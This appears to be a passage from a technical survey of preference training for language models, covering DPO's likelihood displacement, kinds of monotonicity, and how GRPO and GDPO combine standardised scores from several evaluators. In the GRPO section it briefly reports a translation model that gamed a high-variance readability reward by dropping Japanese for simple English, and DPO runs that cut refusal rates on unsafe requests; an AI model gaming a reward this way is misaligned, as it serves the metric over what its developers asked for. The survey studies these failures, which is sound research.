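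Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one caused by missing distinctions and the other by inconsistent preferences. Richer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with a medium number of features. They show that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance.

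This is a weaker case against rich features than it seems. If a richer set of features keeps every distinction the coarser set made, a model using it can reproduce all the coarser model's scores, so the best possible fit can't get worse. Where a medium number of features did better, the cause may have been limited data or the way the researchers fitted the scores.

The evidence that full-size models violate monotonicity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they violate unanimity, which so far comes from constructed examples and linear fits. To check unanimity, developers can set aside pairs on which every principle or annotator agrees and count how many the trained reward reverses. To check monotonicity, they can take one training step on a single comparison and see whether the preferred answer's score falls relative to the scores of answers outside that comparison.

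## Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, without a reward model. The model often gives the preferred response a lower probability after this training than before.

### A loss that measures only the gap

DPO follows from the reward-model method in a few steps of algebra, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out:

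1. Suppose a reward model already exists. The best policy gives each response a probability of π = π₀ × e^(reward/β) / Z, where π₀ is the response's probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Rearranging gives reward = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels.
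4. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry fit in place of rewards.

For a preferred response y and a rejected response z, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(z)/π₀(z)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. In words, the loss falls when y's probability has grown by a larger factor than z's, or shrunk by a smaller one.

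Suppose y and z both start at 10%. If y rises to 20% and z stays at 10%, y's factor is twice z's. If y falls to 1% and z to 0.5%, y's factor is again twice z's, so the loss is the same. In the second case, 98.5% of the probability belongs to responses that nobody compared. The normalising term Z was the only part of the formula that involved those responses, and it cancelled in step 3.

Lowering z also widens the gap with a smaller change in probability than raising y does. Cutting z from 2% to 1% reduces the loss as much as raising y from 20% to 40%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the rejected response's large influence on the loss to this property of logarithms.

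The loss also measures how much the preferred response's probability has risen relative to the other's since the starting model, so it can fall while the other response remains more likely. If the preferred response y goes from 1% to 2% and z from 20% to 10%, the loss falls, but the model still gives z five times as often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that training can stall at this point because the gradient shrinks as y's relative gain grows. They add constraints that require the preferred response to be more likely.

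### An example with three responses

Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 60% of the time, "Never" 30% and "Yes" 10%, and an evaluator prefers "No" to "Never". To keep the arithmetic simple, let training change only one number, t, which measures how far the model avoids negative wording. It lowers the score of "Never" by 2t and that of "No" by t, and raises the score of "Yes" by t. The probabilities are proportional to the starting probability times e^score:

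| t | No | Never | Yes | No ÷ Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 60.4% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 17.3% | 25.8% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 14.8 |

The DPO loss falls from each row to the next because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never". The probability of "No" itself rises slightly at first, then falls, because "Yes" gains more probability than "Never" loses. By the last row, the model almost always outputs "Yes", although it was trained only to prefer "No" to "Never".

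This happens here because the three responses share a feature, as answers do under a linear reward model. It could not happen if each response had its own independent score, as each model does on a plain Bradley–Terry leaderboard.

### What researchers have measured

Arka Pal and colleagues reported the problem in early 2024. According to *MaPPO* (2025), they and a second group showed by analysis and experiment that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

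Their simplest experiment resembles the example above. They trained models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. The table gives the preferred word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
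|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

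Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most of the data only ranked one refusal above another.

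Likelihood displacement differs slightly from a failure of monotonicity. Displacement is a change in the model from before to after training on a whole dataset, whereas monotonicity concerns the effect of adding one preference to the data. A preferred response could lose probability because of other pairs in the data, even if its own comparison limited the loss. The one-prompt experiment rules this out, because its data contain only one comparison.

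Bareilles and colleagues came closer to a direct test in June 2025. They trained six Llama models, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They measured the scores of the preferred and rejected responses just before and after each training step. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Base models behaved as expected somewhat more often than instruct models, but not consistently.

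More training seems to make the decline worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the other three. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows the probabilities of both responses falling in Pythia-410M, a much smaller model.

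*ACPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that process images as well as text. The preferred response's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. The early rise and later decline match the example with "No" and "Never". But a reward of +2 means the preferred response was still more likely than before training, so by Razin and colleagues' definition this is not displacement.

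These experiments used small language models released in 2023 and 2024. The results show that the effect is easy to produce, but not how common it is in the largest current models, whose developers rarely publish such measurements.

### Four kinds of monotonicity

Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several properties that a developer might want when an evaluator prefers y to z. Four of them can be checked against the example, as t goes from 0 to 1:

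| Kind | What must not fall | "No" preferred to "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | y's lead over z | Rises by 1 |
| Individual score | y's own score | Falls by 1 |
| Individual probability | y's probability | Falls from 60% to 41% |
| Fully pairwise | y's lead over every other response | Lead over "Yes" falls by 2 |

The two individual kinds of monotonicity also require that z's score or probability doesn't rise. Fully pairwise monotonicity guarantees that y's probability doesn't fall, because that probability depends only on y's leads over the other responses. A change in a response's own score doesn't guarantee a change in its probability in the same direction. Between t = 0 and t = 0.1, "No" loses score but gains probability, because "Never" loses more score.

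For DPO, Bareilles and colleagues prove pairwise monotonicity in a local form. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and a developer adds a preference for y over z with a very small weight ε. The minimum moves slightly, and y's lead over z changes by approximately

ε × pull × gᵀH⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the lead with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The pull is how strongly the new comparison favours a larger lead, and it is always positive for DPO. If the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum, gᵀH⁻¹g is also positive, so the lead grows.

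The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The scores and the loss are smooth functions of the parameters.
- A clear preference for y always favours a larger lead. This excludes a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed lead and pulls back any lead that exceeds it.
- The model is at a minimum, and the loss rises in every direction from it.
- The new comparison has a very small weight.
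- The lead responds to at least one parameter.

Bareilles and colleagues consider the small weight realistic, since one comparison among many thousands has little influence. The assumption that training reaches a minimum is more doubtful. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit them all, the loss keeps falling as the leads grow, so there is no minimum. Developers also usually stop training after at most a few passes through the data. A small step on one comparison alone still widens its lead, but real training steps combine many comparisons, and the others can narrow it.

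The stronger kinds need much more than this. For individual scores, the proof requires that a push on one response's score moves that response at least as far as it moves any other, and this must hold for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10²⁵ possible responses just five pieces long. The effects add up over more words in a longer response, so a push on a short answer can easily move a longer, similar answer further. Bareilles and colleagues' measurements and the one-word experiments show that the stronger kinds fail in some language models.

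### Where the lost probability goes

Training on a comparison pushes the model in the direction of the difference between the two responses, so whatever they have in common cancels. "No" and "Never" share their main meaning, so little of that meaning remains in the difference, which can point away from both words. Razin and colleagues prove that, when each response is a single word, another word gains more probability the more closely its internal representation lines up with this difference. This is why "Yes" can gain probability from a comparison between "No" and "Never".

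For longer responses, their similarity score, called CHES, is a·b − a·a, where a is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each word of the preferred response and b is the same sum for the rejected response. The same test shows when a linear reward model will lower the preferred answer's score, and a higher value again predicts a larger fall.

They checked this on UltraFeedback by training models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in CHES score. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores the preferred responses gained probability. The number of differing words barely predicted these changes, although Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with few differences in wording cause the problem. Two refusals with no sentence in common can still have similar representations inside the model. Pairs with high scores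 also tended to have a longer rejected response, which makes b longer and a·b larger.

Displacement can also occur because the model learns parts of the preferred response instead of the whole. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves this for a toy model that ignores word order. Suppose the preferred answer is "take two tablets with food" and the rejected one is "take two tablets with wine". Only the word "food" favours the preferred answer, so DPO keeps raising that word's probability. Eventually "food food food food food" becomes the toy model's most likely output, and the probability of the preferred answer approaches zero.

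Much of the probability can also go to whatever the model was already most likely to say. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down only the last one. The step raises the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the four probabilities become 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely word gains ten percentage points, and the two in the middle lose probability, although the step didn't push them down directly.

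If the responses are single words, DPO cancels this side effect by pushing up the preferred word. Longer responses soon diverge, and from then on DPO pushes down each word of the rejected text in a context where it pushes up no preferred word. The side effect is strongest when the rejected text was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it.

### Holding up the preferred response

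The most common fix adds a second term to the loss, −λ log π(y), which rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both used such a term. Pal and colleagues proposed a version that penalises the model only when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value.

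In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) finds that it largely stops the probability of preferred responses from falling, but that the model still gets worse at tasks outside the training data. The falling probability therefore cannot be the only cause of the worse performance.

The difficult part is choosing its weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, describe each training step as a push up on the preferred response and a push down on the rejected one. Different losses give the two pushes different weights, and DPO makes them equal. Suppose the gradients of the two log-probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the rejected response's gradient is 1.25 times as long. Chen and colleagues' equations then give these rates of change:

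| Weight on preferred : rejected | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 (DPO) | −0.13 | −0.44 | +0.31 |
| 1.25 : 1 | +0.13 | −0.16 | +0.28 |
| 2 : 1 | +0.88 | +0.69 | +0.19 |
| 4 : 1 | +2.88 | +2.94 | −0.06 |

Only a ratio between about 1.13 and 1.39 raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. At four to one, the rejected response gains faster than the preferred one, so the added term removes pairwise monotonicity, the only kind DPO had. Bareilles and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover losses with such a term. With a fixed λ, the ratio tends to drift towards the four-to-one end of the table, because DPO's own pushes weaken as the gap grows and the added push doesn't. Chen and colleagues often saw both responses rise under a loss of this type.

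Their own method, reward calibration, measures the two gradients throughout training and adjusts the weights towards the middle of the safe range. It works with many losses and adds little training time. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but on Qwen2.5-7B only from 44.8% to 45.3%. The large gain is hard to interpret because, without calibration, the Mistral model scored 22.7% on a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give, yet did as well as the others on school mathematics. Something specific to that run or its evaluation may have gone wrong. For losses that already worked well on Mistral, calibration changed the average by less than 0.4 points.

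### Removing similar pairs

Developers can also filter the training data instead of changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and trained with ordinary DPO. Refusal rates then rose by more than they did with the term added to the loss. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or neither was.

This addresses the cause, since it removes the comparisons that are least informative about what the developer wants. But it discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, while keeping more caused refusals to drop again. The score also depends on the model, so a dataset needs to be checked again for each new model. Some goals also depend on the similar pairs. For example, a developer who wants the model to refuse politely needs comparisons between polite and rude refusals.

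### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues trace part of the problem to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They show that the DPO loss also fits a version of the training problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If a response's probability is t times its starting value, its penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, not at t = 1. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best solution to that version cuts every response in the data to about 37% of its starting probability or less.

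They replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, and call the result SquaredPO. In their experiment, preferred responses still lost probability, but less of it, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling in every later one. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the starting model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
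|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids the damage from training too long, but so does stopping DPO after one pass. Neither method improved much on the starting model, so the experiment tests harm better than benefit. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above to prevent displacement, but they do not prove that this condition is sufficient.

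Researchers have proposed many other losses, and several, including *MaPPO*, reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response. It is less clear whether these losses make models more capable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares plain DPO with 20 variants on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and finds none significantly better. The test could easily have missed small improvements. If scores varied as much between runs of each variant as between runs of plain DPO, a variant would have needed a lead of about six percentage points to be significant. Still, a loss can keep the preferred response likely without making the model noticeably better.

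### When a falling probability is harmless

Some researchers expect the preferred response's probability to fall. *From r to Q* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, considers the common practice of fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses before DPO. No other model could give the fine-tuned model's typical responses a higher average log-probability. Any further change must therefore lower this average, by an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model and the new one. If the preferred responses are typical of the starting model, their average log-probability must fall, whatever the model learns from DPO. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the preferred responses stayed above their starting probabilities.

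The argument explains part of the decline in ordinary training, but it concerns an average, so it doesn't account for a particular response's fall from 85% to 1%. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without the initial fine-tuning. Even a predicted decline can do harm, and Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO in this setting favours responses outside the data over all those in it.

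A better reason not to worry is that one exact text matters little when many others would do just as well. A chatbot can explain painkillers in thousands of ways, and the probability of one explanation can fall while the chance of a good explanation rises. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two similar methods. The models that gave preferred responses a higher probability did not reliably win more comparisons against other chatbots. Those models remembered facts better, but a slightly lower probability for preferred responses made answers more varied and helped with new kinds of prompts.

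Shi and colleagues also found signs that the decline has gone too far. One is that the model's ten most likely next words together lose probability, which makes its output more random. Another is that its choice among those ten becomes less varied while the preferred response is still losing probability, which suggests that the model is coming to favour other words.

These results fit Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. The risk is greater where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where several studies found that DPO lowers performance. When a correct solution loses probability, most of the alternatives are wrong. Refusals carry the same risk, because the main alternative to refusing a dangerous request is to comply. In such cases a developer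 can sample new answers from the trained model to check whether it still answers correctly or still refuses, since this can't be determined from the loss or the preferred response's probability.

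## Adding up standardised scores from several evaluators

Direct preference optimisation trains on comparisons collected in advance. Many developers instead sample several new responses to each prompt during training, score them, and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If there are several evaluators, developers must first combine their scores, and a popular method of doing so can put a response behind a rival because an evaluator gave that response a higher score.

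### Scoring responses against their own group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes G responses to one prompt, and each gets a reward r. Its *advantage* is the standardised reward:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes much less compute.

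The simplest way to use several evaluators is to add their scores and standardise the sum, but the evaluator whose scores vary most then has the most influence on the result. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly this standardised sum, called the advantage, correlates with each evaluator's scores. For two unrelated evaluators with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more, and the model learned to raise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words. Eventually the model stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the text in simple English.

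Their solution is to standardise each evaluator's scores separately and then add them. Multiplying all of one evaluator's scores by ten then no longer changes the order of the responses, so developers don't have to tune the scales by hand. An AI judge preferred translations from a model trained this way to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

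*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed nearly the same method for a different reason. Suppose there are two responses and two pass/fail tests, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the second response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Standardising each test separately gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. GDPO also allows a weight for each evaluator, then standardises the totals across the whole training batch, which contains many groups.

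In Liu and colleagues' tests on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Later results are less consistent. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained the same model on a similar task and tested it on new prompts. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with three rewards, where GRPO's results varied widely between runs, but slightly lower with two and with four. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed attempts with GDPO variants. It attributes two to a diluted reward signal, one to conflict between rewards, and one partly to implementation problems.

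Developers use the method anyway. Hugging Face's widely used training library offers it as the setting "normalize_then_sum", according to the library's *Paper Index*. *AesCode* (October 2026) uses GDPO to combine seven rewards for code that has to look good when rendered, because the rewards differ in scale and difficulty.

### How a better score puts X behind Y

Suppose three evaluators score three responses out of ten. Evaluator 1 then raises X from 0 to 8 and changes nothing else.

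| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1, before | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Evaluator 1, after | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Evaluator 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Standardised total, before | 0.69 | 0.60 | −1.28 |
| Standardised total, after | 0.87 | 1.01 | −1.88 |

The change moves the lead from X to Y. These totals come from the formula, with equal weights and without GDPO's final step, which doesn't affect the order. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the standard deviation, which shrinks every total by the same factor.

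Evaluator 1's original 0 for X is so far from the other two scores that it raises the standard deviation to 4.50. One point from evaluator 1 then becomes only 0.22 after standardising, and X's ten-point deficit to Y becomes 2.22. When evaluator 1 raises X to 8, the standard deviation drops to 0.82 and one point becomes 1.22. X's standardised deficit to Y therefore grows to 2.45, even though X is now only two points behind.

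Evaluator 2 puts X ahead of Y by 2.31 in both cases, which outweighs a deficit of 2.22 but not one of 2.45. Evaluator 3 scores X and Y equally and is included only to keep Z in last place, because Z would otherwise have led at first.

The result depends on how far evaluator 1 raises X:

| Evaluator 1's score for X | Standard deviation | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
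| 5 | 2.16 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 2.80 | 0.49 |

Y leads only when X's score is between 5 and 8.75. A very low score can therefore hurt X less than a mediocre one, because it also shrinks the standardised differences between evaluator 1's other scores.

Moral philosophers have proposed the same rule, called *variance voting*, for making decisions when unsure which ethical theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that the rule respects unanimous preferences but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how evaluators judge those two. In the example, Y's lead over Z in evaluator 1's standardised scores grows from 0.22 to 1.22, although evaluator 1 changed neither original score.

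### Why X's own total never falls

X's total rises in every row of the table. This holds for any scores:

1. Let d be X's score minus the average of the other responses' scores, and let S be the sum of the others' squared distances from that average. Raising X increases d and leaves S alone.
2. X is d(G − 1)/G above the group mean, and the variance is S/G + (G − 1)d²/G². Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives X's standardised score: (G − 1)d / √(G·S + (G − 1)d²).
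3. If d is positive, divide the top and bottom by d. This gives (G − 1) / √(G·S/d² + G − 1), which can only grow or stay the same as d grows.
4. If d is negative, the score is minus the same expression, so it moves towards zero or stays the same as d rises towards zero.
5. The other evaluators' standardised scores don't change, so X's total can't fall.

If all of an evaluator's scores are equal, the formula is 0/0 and software normally returns 0, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

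X can therefore lose only if a rival gains more than it does. Direct preference optimisation has the opposite problem. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but the preferred response's own probability can fall.

### Choosing a sample and updating the model

If a developer samples three responses and shows the user the one with the highest total, the change from 0 to 8 means the user sees Y instead of X. This is an upward failure, like those under instant-runoff voting.

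In training, the effect depends on how hard the update pushes. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely, and training multiplies each probability by e^(k × total) before rescaling them to sum to one. X's new probability is then:

| Strength of the push, k | Evaluator 1 gives X 0 | Evaluator 1 gives X 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 33.7% |

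With a small push, the higher score makes X more likely, mainly by making Z less likely. With a larger push, Y's lead matters more and X ends up less likely than if evaluator 1 had given it 0. A single training step is usually small, so the immediate effect is harmless. The damage builds up if later groups contain similar responses and training keeps pushing in the same direction, though the totals will change with the groups.

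GDPO's final step can reduce X's advantage immediately, but only in an extreme case. If the batch contained only this group, dividing by the spread of the totals would lower X's advantage from 0.76 to 0.66. In a batch with many groups, one changed score barely affects the divisor.

Failures of this kind require graded scores. If every evaluator only passes or fails a response, changing X from fail to pass brings it level with the responses that passed and puts it ahead of those that failed, so its standardised score can't drop relative to any of theirs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) therefore avoids the problem, because it uses GDPO to train a safety judge on three pass/fail scores. The problem can occur in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, where the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. It can't occur in groups of two, since an evaluator who prefers one response always puts it ahead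 by the same standardised amount.

### When a higher score lowers the total

Other ways of balancing rewards can lack even the guarantee about X's own total. Olaleye and colleagues were concerned about rewards that rise and fall together, such as one for a correct answer and one for a correct answer in the requested format. Adding such rewards double-counts what they have in common. Their method, WAS-PO, standardises the rewards across the batch, then mixes them to remove the overlap before applying the weights.

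This can give a reward a negative weight. If the developer chooses weights a and b, with a larger than b, a higher second reward lowers a response's total score whenever the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer scores worse if it follows the requested format.

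The researchers saw this when they trained a model on school mathematics. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. They suggest replacing negative weights with zero but haven't tested it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also adjusts for correlation, but when applied to GDPO it only multiplies all the advantages by a common factor. This can't reverse a reward, but it doesn't fix GDPO's ordering failures either.

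### Three ways to keep the order monotone

These are the totals for X, Y and Z under GDPO's approach and three alternatives:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise, then add | 0.69, 0.60, −1.28 | 0.87, 1.01, −1.88 |
| Add, then standardise | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 1.20, 0.05, −1.25 |
| Add points for ranks | 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| Divide by fixed standard deviations, then add | 0.69, 0.60, −1.28 | 1.87, 0.00, −1.88 |

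If the scores are added before they are standardised, the raw sums are 20, 20 and 11 before the change and 28, 20 and 11 after it. Subtracting the same mean from each sum and dividing by the same standard deviation can't change their order, so the rule is monotone within the group. But the developer has to put the evaluators on comparable scales. *BalCapRL* (2026) also proves that the rule can't distinguish responses with the same sum. Before the change, X and Y tied at 20 although evaluators 1 and 2 disagreed completely about them.

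Even when the order is right, dividing by the group's standard deviation can distort the size of the update. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both produce the same advantages, although the responses in the second group are almost as good as each other. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a more serious case in agents that rarely succeed. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny auxiliary reward provides all the variation, and standardising magnifies it until training collapses.

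Some developers therefore subtract the mean and skip the division. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained this way. In their tool-calling test, however, a model trained without the division never learned the required format, while one trained with ordinary GRPO got it right 76% of the time.

Evaluator 1 ranks the responses Y, Z, X both before and after the change, so a rule that uses only ranks gives the same result both times. The Borda count is one such rule. It adds up points for each response's ranks, with tied responses sharing points, and it is monotone. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses a weighted Borda count in training. Several judges each rank the whole group of responses, and the combined ranking sets the rewards.

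In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) favour ranks over scores, arguing that reward models learn from comparisons and so order responses more reliably than they score them. With a single reward model, GOPO gives the best response an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. On a summarisation task, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward after 100 training steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, because with eight responses per group GOPO's advantages are typically about 30% larger than GRPO's.

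Ranks discard how much better one response is than another. X gains nothing from an eight-point improvement, and evaluator 1's one-point gap between Y and Z counts as much as the original nine-point gap between Z and X. Ranks also magnify trivial differences, since one response has to come last even if all are excellent. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) adds a safeguard so that training doesn't penalise a correct answer just because the rest of its group was better.

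A developer who wants to preserve the size of score differences can measure each evaluator's standard deviation on earlier data and use that value for every group. The rule is then a weighted sum with constant weights, so raising X's score can't put it behind Y. The table uses the original standard deviations as the fixed values, and X's lead grows from 0.09 to 1.87. The developer still has to update the fixed values as the model improves, and an evaluator whose scores barely differ on a prompt has little influence on the result for that prompt.

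Using the standard deviation of the current batch comes close to this, since one score changes it much less than it changes the standard deviation of a group of three. It can still cause a failure when two totals are nearly equal. Olaleye and colleagues tested a version that standardises each reward across the batch, without removing overlap. With two rewards, its average training reward was 0.965 out of a possible 1.5, compared with 0.986 for GDPO. That version also replaced the group mean with the batch mean, so the small loss may be unrelated to the scale.
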